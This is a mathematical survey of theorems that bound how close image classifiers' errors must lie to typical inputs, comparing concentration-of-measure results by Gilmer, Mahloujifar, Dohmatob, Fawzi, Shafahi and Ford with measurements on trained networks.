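Splitting the errors into separate regions can noticeably reduce the average distance to the nearest error. At n = 500, a random point is on average 0.104 from a single cap that covers 1% of the sphere, but only 0.080 from the nearer of two caps at opposite poles that cover 0.5% each.

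### How far away the cap is

Suppose the cap contains all points whose first coordinate is above some height h. One coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so

μ = P[x_1 > h] ≈ 1 − Φ(h√n)

which gives h ≈ α/√n, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

A point below the cap reaches it fastest along its meridian. The straight-line distance is the difference in height divided by the cosine of the latitude halfway between the two points. In high dimensions nearly everything involved is close to the equator, where this cosine is almost 1, so the distance is very nearly h − x_1. Points inside the cap are at distance zero. If Z is a standard normal number and φ is its density, averaging over the sphere gives

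d(E) ≈ (average of max(α − Z, 0)) / √n = (αΦ(α) + φ(α)) / √n

With an error rate of 1%, α is 2.326 and the bracket is 2.330. For small error rates we can therefore use the simpler formula

d(E) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

This is the height of the cap's edge. Random points have an average height of zero, so their average distance to the cap is about equal to that height.

The proof sketch in the appendix of Gilmer et al. is a little rougher than this. It includes a factor of √2, which is correct for going from the equator to the pole but unnecessary for a cap whose edge is near the equator. It also has Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) instead of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)), although the main text has the correct expression.

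The theorem also fails at an accuracy of exactly 50%. Φ⁻¹(p) is then zero, so the stated limit would make the average distance to the nearest error zero. But a classifier that gets one hemisphere wrong and the other right has an average distance of φ(0)/√n, or about 0.018 at n = 500. Below 50%, the stated limit is negative. The conclusion still holds for accurate classifiers. The simple formula is about 4% too low at an error rate of 10%, and less than 0.2% too low at 1%.

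It is also possible to do without the normal approximation. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, obtained a limit with explicit constants from a result called Marton's blow-up lemma. On the unit sphere, let

ε* = √( 2·ln(1/μ) / (n − 1) )

For any ε above ε*, the lemma guarantees that the share of points farther than ε from the error set is at most exp(−(n − 1)(ε − ε*)²/2). Putting this into the integral for d(E), the part below ε* contributes at most ε*, and the part above it is half of a bell curve with a known area. The result is

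d(E) ≤ ( √(2·ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2) ) / √(n − 1)

At n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.19, nearly twice the cap's 0.104. In exchange it holds for every error rate above zero, and it does not vanish at 50%. (Dohmatob's general theorem is missing the 2 under the first root, but the version for the spheres has it.)

### What the limit amounts to in numbers

The table gives the largest possible average distance to the nearest error on a sphere of radius 1, calculated with the simple formula. The middle column uses the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, and the last column uses the dimension of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common size for photographs.

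| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.0060 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.0096 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.0134 |

These are distances on a sphere, not predictions for photographs. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart in every column. Using the exact size of a cap, which Figiel and colleagues give as an integral, would change each entry by less than 1%.

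The limit on the distance to the nearest error rises slowly as the error rate falls. At n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.104. To double that limit, the error rate must fall to under 2 in a million, and to triple it, to about one in a trillion. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as an exponential decrease in error for a linear increase in distance. If anything, that understates the decrease, since the exponent grows with the square of the distance.

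Higher dimension hurts the classifier just as much. Keeping the limit at 0.104 as n rises from 500 to 3,072 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about 4 in a billion. At n = 150,528, the error rate would have to be below 10^−300, which no test could distinguish from zero.

The limit shrinks with dimension partly because of the choice of scale. The radius stays at 1 as n grows, so each coordinate gets smaller, whereas pixel values don't shrink when an image gets larger. If every coordinate keeps a typical size of 1, the radius is √n, and the limit for a 1% error rate is about 2.3 in every dimension. As n grows, the limit then stays the same while the distances between typical points increase. An attacker can also spread a total change of 2.3 over more coordinates, changing each one less.

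An average distance of 0.104 could in principle hide a large group of points that are far from any error. The inequality rules this out as well. Moving the edge of the cap down by ε shows that the share of the sphere within ε of an error is at least about

Φ(ε√n − α)

In 500 dimensions, if a classifier has a 1% error rate on the inner sphere, at least 11% of the sphere is within 0.05 of an error, 46% within 0.10, 85% within 0.15 and 98% within 0.20. For 99% of the sphere to be more than 0.10 from any error, the error rate must be below about 2.5 in a million.

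Everything outside a cap is also a cap, so by the same reasoning a single cap also puts the errors as far as possible from the points that the classifier gets right. Even so, with a 1% cap at n = 500, the average error is only 0.015 away from a correctly classified point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the sphere are not a special class of error, because nearly any error is a slightly changed version of a point that the classifier labels correctly. The reader with the polka dots had suggested measuring this distance by starting from a misclassified input and finding the smallest change that corrects it.

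### A limit in one direction only

The theorem doesn't explain why a classifier has errors. As the error rate μ goes to zero, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows without limit, so the theorem is compatible with both the perfect quadratic network and the nearly perfect distance-based method in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*.

A large n brings errors close only if the points are also spread out over many dimensions. For example, we could describe each point on an ordinary globe with 500 numbers, the three usual coordinates followed by 497 zeros. The input dimension would be 500, but a 1% error cap on the globe would still be about 1.2 away from a random point on average, more than ten times as far as on the 500-dimensional sphere. Real images lie between these cases, and Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set for MNIST that is much farther from typical digits than trained networks'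 errors are.

There is no corresponding lower limit on the distance to the nearest error. An error set of any size above zero can be scattered finely enough to come as close as we like to every point on the sphere. Szegedy and colleagues' "pockets" would be an error set of this kind. The theorem does not exclude them, but it makes them unnecessary for explaining adversarial examples on the sphere, because errors gathered in one place would also be close to almost every point.

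The one-sidedness is easy to miss in the paper's first abstract, also used for the ICLR workshop, which described a "fundamental tradeoff" between the amount of test error and the average distance to the nearest error. Another commenter under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* had to reread the abstract several times because of the word "tradeoff". It normally means giving up some of one good thing to get more of another, but here test error is bad, and low error and large distance go together. The September 2018 version has "fundamental bound" instead.

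Adversarial training on images often raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Theorem 5.1 does not predict this tradeoff. On the sphere, a more accurate classifier can be more robust, though it need not be.

### Trained networks compared with the limit

How much the theorem explains depends on how far real networks fall below its limit on the distance to the nearest error. If a network's errors were ten times closer than its error rate requires, most of its vulnerability would need another explanation, such as a badly shaped boundary. If they were about as far away as the limit allows, only a lower error rate could move them much farther.

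Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 networks with the limit, using three architectures and five sizes of training set, with four runs of each combination. The architectures ranged from the quadratic network to a ReLU network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. At various points during training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from a million random samples, and the average distance to the nearest error by running their manifold attack from 100 random points. They plotted the limit both from the approximate formula and from measurements of actual caps.

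The measured distances were close to the limit for all three architectures. Some networks appeared slightly better than the limit allows, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates. The attack may also have contributed, since it overestimates the distance whenever it misses the nearest error. The true distances could therefore be somewhat farther below the limit than the plot suggests.

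Gilmer et al. were surprised that such a large network behaved so much like the quadratic one, and took this as evidence that the boundaries have a similar geometry. That inference seems weaker than the measurements. The quadratic network squares its inputs, so it gives x and −x the same answer. Its errors therefore always come in opposite pairs and can never form a single cap. At an error rate of 1%, as calculated above, the nearest error is about a quarter closer with two opposite caps than with one. Error sets of quite different shapes can therefore be close to the limit, although being close does rule out errors scattered finely across the whole sphere.

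The comparison also leaves out networks that make no errors in a million samples, because their error rates can't be measured. At n = 500, an error rate of one in a million corresponds to a limit of about 0.21 on the average distance to the nearest error, so the experiment shows little about networks whose errors could be farther away than that.

The ReLU network with the 0.18 average distance is one of these, and it had moved away from the limit. At the limit, its error rate would have been nearly 3 in 100,000, and it would have misclassified about 280 of the 10 million random points on the inner sphere, but it misclassified none. That makes an error rate above 3 in 10 million unlikely, and at error rates of 1 to 3 in 10 million the limit is 0.22 to 0.23. The nearest errors could therefore have been about a quarter farther away with no change in accuracy. The gap is wider if the true error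 rate is lower still or if the attack missed closer errors.

During training at n = 500, the distance to the nearest error soon levelled off at around 0.18, even though the network's average loss on new points fell below one in a billion. At n = 100 it levelled off at about 0.7. By the theorem, an average distance that large is possible only if the error rate is below one in a trillion. If the attack found the nearest errors, it therefore gives a much tighter estimate of the error rate here than random testing could.

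## The same argument for other data distributions

The proof for the sphere uses only one fact about spheres, a lower limit on how much a set grows when we add every point within a fixed distance of it. Mathematicians have proved such limits for many other spaces. By the end of 2018, four more papers had used them to extend Gilmer and colleagues' argument to other kinds of data.

The theorems differ in what they assume about the data and in how they define an adversarial example. The definition matters because it determines whether a classifier that makes no errors can still have adversarial examples.

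### Spaces where almost everything is near any large set

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved the most general version for error sets. Their proof needs only the concentration function κ(b), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set filling at least half of it, so it doesn't require knowing which shape grows least.

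Their definition of an adversarial example is the error-region one, so the classifier must be wrong about the changed input. The theorem has two steps:

1. If the error rate μ(E) is above κ(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
2. If κ(b₂) is also at most γ, at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

To prove step 1, suppose that at most half of the inputs lie within b₁ of an error, and let S be the rest. S fills at least half of the space, so at most κ(b₁) of the space is farther than b₁ from S. The error set is bigger than that, so some error must lie within b₁ of a point in S. This is a contradiction, because every point in S is farther than b₁ from every error. Step 2 follows by applying the definition of κ to the inputs within b₁ of an error, since step 1 shows that they fill more than half of the space.

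The result is most useful in what mathematicians call normal Lévy families. These are spaces, one for each dimension n, with

κ(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n)

where k₁ and k₂ don't depend on n. Any distance above

( √ln(k₁/μ(E)) + √ln(k₁/γ) ) / √(k₂ · n)

is then enough to bring 1 − γ of the inputs within reach of an error. (The theorem as printed has both logarithms under a single root, which makes the distance too small, but the proof gives the sum of two roots.) For the sphere, k₁ is √(π/8) and k₂ is about 1/2. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula puts 99% of the sphere within 0.26 of an error. The exact calculation with a spherical cap gives 0.21, so the more general argument loses about a quarter.

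In return, it covers many more spaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues list Gaussian distributions, the solid ball, the cube, the rotations of n-dimensional space, and the orderings of n objects, where the distance between two orderings is the number of positions at which they differ. Their list also includes every product distribution, meaning one in which the n entries of an input are independent of each other. The entries can be bits, words or anything else, and the distance is the number of entries that an attacker changes. An inequality due to Michel Talagrand gives

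share of inputs more than b changes away from an error ≤ exp(−b²/n) / μ(E)

If a classifier's inputs each have 10,000 independent entries and its error rate is 1%, an attacker can get from 99% of inputs to a misclassified one by changing at most 304 entries. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the exact worst case for random bits, which is about 234 entries. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal.

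The argument fits training sets better, because a training set of m independent examples is a single point in a product space, with one example per entry. Suppose that 1% of all possible training sets would lead a deterministic learning algorithm to mislabel a particular test input. Then, by the same inequality, an attacker can make 99% of training sets cause this mistake by replacing about 3√m examples in each, or 680 out of 50,000. The replacements can all have correct labels. The attacker must know the whole training set and the test input in advance, and the proof gives no efficient way of finding the replacements.

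The main theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, because an error rate of zero is never above κ(b₁), but it may apply to a very good one. In a normal Lévy family, the distance to an error goes to zero as n grows even if the error rate also falls, as long as the error rate falls more slowly than exponentially.

### Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality

Dohmatob started from a condition on the data distribution that makes sets grow fast, which is another of Talagrand's inequalities. It compares two ways of measuring how much a distribution μ differs from a second distribution ν:

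W(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(ν‖μ) )

We can picture μ as a pile of sand to be reshaped into ν. W is the root-mean-square distance the sand travels under the plan that minimizes this distance. KL is the relative entropy, which is small when ν only mildly changes how probable each input is. The condition requires the inequality to hold for every ν with the same σ, so a mild change in the probabilities never requires moving much sand far.

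For a Gaussian distribution, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. A distribution made of two clumps with a gap between them doesn't satisfy the condition for any σ, because making one clump slightly more probable is a very mild change but requires moving probability across the whole gap.

The condition leads to adversarial examples quite directly. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in one class, and let ν be the same distribution restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The restriction multiplies the density there by 1/μ(E), so the relative entropy is ln(1/μ(E)). There is therefore a plan that carries every input of the class into the error set, over a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2·ln(1/μ(E))). No plan can do better on average than moving each input to its nearest error, so

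d(E) ≤ σ · √( 2 · ln(1/μ(E)) )

On the unit sphere, σ is 1/√(n − 1), so the limit is 0.136 at n = 500 and an error rate of 1%. Dohmatob's published formula gives a weaker limit of 0.19. It has an extra term because it comes from a proof about the share of inputs far from any error.

That proof is Marton's blow-up lemma, and it uses the condition twice. Let F be the set of inputs farther than ε from every error. Turning the distribution of errors into the distribution on F means moving all the sand by at least ε. We could do it in two stages, first from the errors to μ and then from μ to F, and the condition limits the cost of each stage:

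ε ≤ σ√( 2·ln(1/μ(E)) ) + σ√( 2·ln(1/μ(F)) )

If ε is well above the first term, the second term must make up the difference, which is possible only if F is very small.

Many distributions satisfy the condition, including a Gaussian, any density whose logarithm curves downwards at least as sharply as a Gaussian's, and the uniform distribution on a sphere or another closed surface with positive Ricci curvature. Multiplying the density by a factor that stays between two positive constants preserves the condition, with a larger σ. Applying a map that stretches distances by at most a factor L also preserves it, with Lσ in place of σ. Dohmatob used this last rule to recover versions of the results for generators and for the cube described below.

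Under the corrupted-instance definition used here, an adversarial example is a changed input that the classifier labels differently from the true class of the original. The theorem gives no limit for a class on which the classifier is perfect, because ln(1/μ(E)) is then infinite. But no classifier can be perfect when the classes overlap. If two classes are Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart, even the best possible classifier gets about 2.3% of each class wrong, so the theorem applies to it too.

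### Images from a smooth generator

Samples from these distributions don't look much like photographs, but generative networks can turn simple random vectors into fairly convincing images. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) models the data with such a network. The generator g turns a latent vector z, made up of d independent standard normal numbers, into an image g(z).

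They assume that the generator is smooth, in the sense that nearby latent vectors produce similar images. The modulus of continuity is a function ω that makes this precise:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω( ‖z − z′‖ )

If the generator never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, then ω(t) = L·t. The assumption is weaker than this because it allows ω(0) to be above zero. The images can then jump, for instance from one kind of object to another, but the theorem only covers changes larger than the jump.

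Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so they count any change that alters the classifier's answer. If no label takes more than half of the images, then

share of images with a differently labelled image within η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2), where t = ω⁻¹(η)

Each latent vector takes the label that the classifier gives its image, so the classifier also divides up latent space, where the distribution is exactly Gaussian. Among sets with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a given distance. This gives a lower bound on the probability of lying within that distance of any label's region. Nearly every latent vector is close to one with a different label, and because the generator is smooth, their images are close too. Both images come from the generator, so the change stays on the data manifold.

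With two equally common labels, at least half of all latent vectors are within 0.67 of a differently labelled one. With ten, the distance is 0.36. Neither distance depends on the latent dimension d or on the number of pixels, but d matters because the length of a latent vector is about √d. A step of 0.36 is therefore 3.6% of that length at d = 100 and 0.36% at d = 10,000. If we scale the images so that their typical norm is also √d, a change of 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer on more than 80% of them. This change is small relative to the norm only if L is much smaller than √d. The globe described with 500 numbers does not count against this version of the argument, which depends on the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

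A classifier reaches the limit if its boundaries are flat in latent space and the smoothness inequality is exact. Complicated boundaries do much worse. Suppose a classifier divides latent space into cubes of side 1 and labels them alternately, like a chessboard. At d = 100, more than 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of the other label. With flat boundaries, that share can be as low as 4%.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered changes that take the image off the data manifold. For any classifier, they constructed another that labels the closest image the generator can make to its input. The new classifier gives the same answers on the manifold, and the smallest change of any kind that alters an answer is at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold change that does. So a classifier can largely avoid off-manifold attacks in principle, but not the on-manifold ones that the theorem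 describes. They also showed that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share δ of images, a single small change alters both answers for most images. The share of images affected is at most 2δ lower than in the theorem for one classifier. This would help explain why attacks on one network often work on another.

They then calculated the limit for two real generators with d = 100, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the size of change that alters the answer on a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical image norm.

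| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 36% | 10% |
| Ordinary networks, changes on the manifold | 3.1–3.3% | 0.48–0.59% |
| Ordinary networks, any change | 0.39–1.4% | 0.020–0.023% |
| Adversarially trained network, changes on the manifold | – | 0.83% |
| Adversarially trained network, any change | – | 0.20% |

On the concentric spheres, trained networks came close to the theoretical limit. Here they fall short of it by a factor of about 10 in the best case and 500 in the worst, so the theorem accounts for little of the vulnerability that Fawzi and colleagues measured. Part of the gap probably comes from the estimate of ω, which has to allow for the places where the generator changes fastest. The gap is much smaller in latent space, where distances don't involve ω. The limit there is 1.6% of the latent vector's typical length, and the networks' distances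 are between 0.25% and 0.66%.

### Several classes on one sphere

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues studied classes that share a single sphere or cube. Their results also count class changes, so an input of class c has an adversarial example if some point within ε of it has a label other than c.

The argument for other data distributions assumes that no class packs too much of its probability into a small region. On the sphere, V_c is the highest density of class c divided by the uniform density. V_c is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and 10 for one spread evenly over a tenth of it.

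The proof has four steps. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c, and suppose R covers at most half of the sphere.

1. The points outside R cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of them cover at least as much as the points within ε of a half-sphere. At most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere remains.
3. An input of class c is safe, meaning correctly labelled with no other label within ε, only if it lies in this remainder.
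4. Class c gives the remainder at most V_c times its share of the sphere.

Therefore

P[safe] ≤ V_c · √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)·ε²/2 )

With uniform density, n = 500 and ε = 0.2, the exponential is 4.6 × 10^−5 and the limit is 2.9 × 10^−5, so fewer than 1 point in 10,000 is safe. Distance here is measured along the surface. Straight-line distances are shorter, so the limit also holds for them.

The conclusion barely changes if a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the northern half of the sphere and the other over the southern half. V_c is then 2, and at most 6 points in 100,000 are safe from a change of 0.2, even when the classifier's boundary is exactly on the equator.

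### The cube

Pixel values have fixed upper and lower limits, so images lie in a cube, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1 in every dimension. Nobody knows a single shape that grows least in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues borrowed the Gaussian result. Take n independent standard normal numbers and replace each number z by Φ(z). The new numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so this map turns the Gaussian distribution into the uniform distribution on the cube. The slope of Φ is never above 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the map shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 of its original length. Sets in the cube must therefore grow at least 2.5 times as fast as the Gaussian result guarantees:

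vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·ε )

The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. Let U_c be the highest density of class c, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1. If the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, then

P[safe] ≤ U_c · exp(−π·ε²) / (2π·ε)

The published theorem has exp(−2π·ε²) instead. The error comes from the appendix, which writes the normal curve as exp(−t²) rather than exp(−t²/2). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed it and give the correct exponent. The published formula is false for large ε. For example, suppose a classifier divides the cube by whether an image's average pixel value is above 1/2. In a cube with many dimensions, about 2.1 × 10^−12 of the volume is on the brighter side and more than 2 away from the darker side, which exceeds the published limit of 0.97 × 10^−12. For very concentrated classes, the correction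 makes the guaranteed distance about 1.4 times as long.

With U_c = 1, the corrected formula implies that 99% of points lie within 0.95 of a point with a different label. Two random points in a CIFAR-10-sized cube are about 22.6 apart, and spreading a change of 0.95 evenly across an image alters each pixel value by about 4 on the 0–255 scale. However, these figures apply only to a class of random noise images, because that is what U_c = 1 describes.

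The limit weakens quickly as classes become more concentrated. Suppose that all pixel values in a class are below 1/2 and otherwise random. The class then occupies a fraction 2^−n of the cube, so U_c is 2^n. At n = 3,072, ε must reach 26 before the formula guarantees anything, while two random images from the class are only about 11 apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this happens whenever a class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n, because U_c then grows exponentially. Enlarging images by copying pixels has the same effect. Whether photographs are concentrated in this way is an empirical question.

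If the data lie on a thin manifold, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold by adding a little random noise to each pixel before applying the theorem. This makes U_c finite but still large, because noise of up to 0.01 in either direction spreads a single image over only 0.02^n of the cube's volume.

They also proved a version for attacks that change a limited number of pixel values by any amount. If an attack can change k values, the share of safe inputs is at most 2·U_c·exp(−k²/n). With U_c = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 values is enough for at least 99% of inputs to be misclassified.

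### Why the maximum norm is different

No single pixel changes by more than the Euclidean length of the whole change. An adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε is therefore also within ε in the maximum norm, so the cube theorem holds unchanged for that norm. It isn't much use there, because changes of interest are around 0.03 per pixel, and for ε = 0.03 and U_c = 1 the upper bound on the probability of being safe is 5.3, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

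A better proof could not remedy this, because the theorem has to hold for every classifier, and some classifiers are robust in the maximum norm. One example is a classifier that looks at a single pixel and answers according to whether its value is above 1/2. If that pixel's value is uniformly distributed, a change of 0.03 per pixel can change the answer on only 6% of images, in any dimension. A classifier that uses the average of all n pixels is far more fragile, since an attacker can push every pixel in the same direction, and a change of about 0.3/√n per pixel is typically enough to change the answer.

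Dohmatob's corollary for the maximum norm gives a limit √n times smaller than the Euclidean one, and it is wrong for the same reason. Suppose a class is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the classifier errs only when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. According to the corollary, changing each coordinate by 0.061 leaves at most 1% of inputs correctly classified. But only the first coordinate affects whether the classifier errs, so it still classifies 98.8% of inputs correctly. The proof uses the inequality between the two norms in the wrong direction. The corollary does hold for norms such as the sum of the absolute changes.

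Having many classes makes the cube theorem more useful in the maximum norm. With 1,000 classes, at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube, and smaller regions have a larger share of their volume near their boundary. If a class's inputs are spread evenly over such a region, the sharper form of the inequality implies that at least 58% of them are within 0.1 of a point with another label.

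### What happens to a perfect classifier

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are wrong to credit Gilmer and colleagues with showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples on the concentric spheres. Only the theorems about class changes give results of that kind, and even they don't cover this task. A perfect classifier gives the whole inner sphere one label, so an attacker who stays on the sphere can't change the label, and Shafahi and colleagues' sphere theorem requires a label that covers at most half of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier impossibility result that does cover perfect classifiers, but for a different artificial dataset.

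The general argument also works for class changes. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that the classifier doesn't give nearly all of the space the same label. We can then sort the labels into two groups that each cover a substantial part of the space. In a concentrated space, almost every input is close to both groups. One of the groups doesn't include the input's own label, so there is a differently labelled input nearby. The proof doesn't use the true labels, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors.

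But a perfect classifier isn't making a mistake when a small change to the input changes its output. In the example with two half-spheres, an attacker who moves a point across the equator changes its true class, and the classifier correctly changes its label. The true labelling is itself a classifier, so the theorems about class changes apply to it too. If their assumptions held for photographs at some small ε, most photographs would be within ε of one that truly shows something else. People generally don't find that changes they can hardly see alter what a photograph shows. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either human vision is also easy to fool with small changes, or no smooth generator with a very high latent dimension describes natural images. The theorems about error sets don't lead to this dilemma, because the true labelling has no errors.

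In the table, L is the largest factor by which the generator stretches any distance. The last three results also require that no label covers more than half of the data space, or at least that the label in question does not.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | A changed input is adversarial if its label differs from | The distance depends on | Does a perfect classifier escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
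| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | its own true class | error rate, 1/√n | yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any strongly concentrated space | its own true class | error rate, κ | yes, except in the appendix version |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality | the original's true class | error rate, σ | yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | the original's predicted label | L, number of classes | no |
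| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Class density at most V_c | the original's true class | V_c, 1/√n | no |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Class density at most U_c | the original's true class | U_c | no |

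## Errors in random noise and errors near clean images

Each theorem above assumes something about the data distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk avoided this problem by adding random noise to one photograph at a time.

Ford and colleagues add an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to each of the n values of a clean image x_0. The noisy copies have a known distribution, a Gaussian centred on x_0, whatever the image shows. Networks make many more errors on noisy images than on clean ones, so error rates on noisy images are easy to measure. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise doesn't change the true label, so the error set around a picture of a dog contains every nearby point that the network labels as something else.

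### A flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near x_0 is a flat plane at distance d, with errors everywhere beyond it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the image across. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so this part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, and the error rate in noise is

μ = P[σ·Z > d] = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for the distance gives

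d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

which is positive when μ is below one half. An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at 2.33σ. At σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a distance of 0.23.

The input dimension n affects how far the noisy images are from x_0, typically σ√n, although it doesn't appear in the formula. In three dimensions this distance is 0.17, so the noisy images are typically closer than the nearest error. At n = 3,072 it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A network that gets 99% of noisy images right at a typical distance of 5.54 can therefore still have an error at 0.23, because in high dimensions very little of the random noise moves the image towards the plane.

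Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already studied this relationship in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that a classifier can be much more robust to random noise than to the worst change of the same size, as long as its boundary doesn't curve too sharply.

### What holds for any boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require a flat boundary, but it concerns the distance from a noisy image rather than from the clean one. If x is a noisy copy of x_0 and the error set E has probability μ under the noise, then

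P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

with equality when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. At ε = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. So if the error rate is below 50%, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

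The clean image can be much farther from the nearest error than a typical noisy image is. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image x_0 and wrong everywhere beyond. At n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, it would get about 1% of noisy images wrong. The typical noisy image would lie just inside the boundary, only about 0.16 from an error, so the inequality would hold. Mathematically, a real network could behave like this. The argument about clean images therefore depends on measurements showing that real boundaries are more like planes than spheres.

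Ford and colleagues also calculated how low a network's error rate in noise would have to be for the noisy images themselves to be robust. A change of Euclidean length 5 is almost invisible on an ImageNet photograph. For the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10^−15. Their own network, trained at that noise level, misclassified about 40% of noisy test images.

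The same formula gives a guarantee for clean images if we change the classifier. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a smoothed classifier, which labels an image by taking a vote of the original network's answers on noisy copies. If the network labels a share p of the copies correctly, and p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this radius is again 0.23. According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), no better guarantee can be derived from p alone. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still have errors closer to the image.

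### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested five networks. Three were for CIFAR-10: the ordinary and adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without. The study included no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one.

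For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times σ. In their plots, most images lie close to this line. The adversarially trained network departs from it most, and its errors are farther away than its performance in noise would predict. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerable σ and the distance, but noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

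They then tested how close five networks came to the isoperimetric limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. By this estimate, all five networks were close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy images mainly by making errors in noise rarer.

Two-dimensional slices through image space show what this looks like for single photographs. Each slice contains the clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with PGD. In both of the main examples, the two errors belong to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. The distances match the flat-boundary formula less well:

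- For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, the formula predicted an error at 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. The caption gives the error rate as 0.21%, which would actually put the error at 0.114. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.
- For an ImageNet photograph of a panda at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

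These predictions are within a factor of two, which is good for such a simple model. But the panda also had a much closer error. When the attack could produce any wrong label, it found an image only 0.024 away that the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were also flat, the network would classify about 38% of the noisy copies as "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report the actual share, so we can't tell whether the formula worked or clearly failed in this case.

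More recent measurements show that the boundaries bend. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest boundary to each. They repeated the search until they had 50 directions per image, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The boundary stayed close, with its distance growing slowly from one direction to the next. A single flat boundary would give only one such direction, because any direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong label, would give at most nine.

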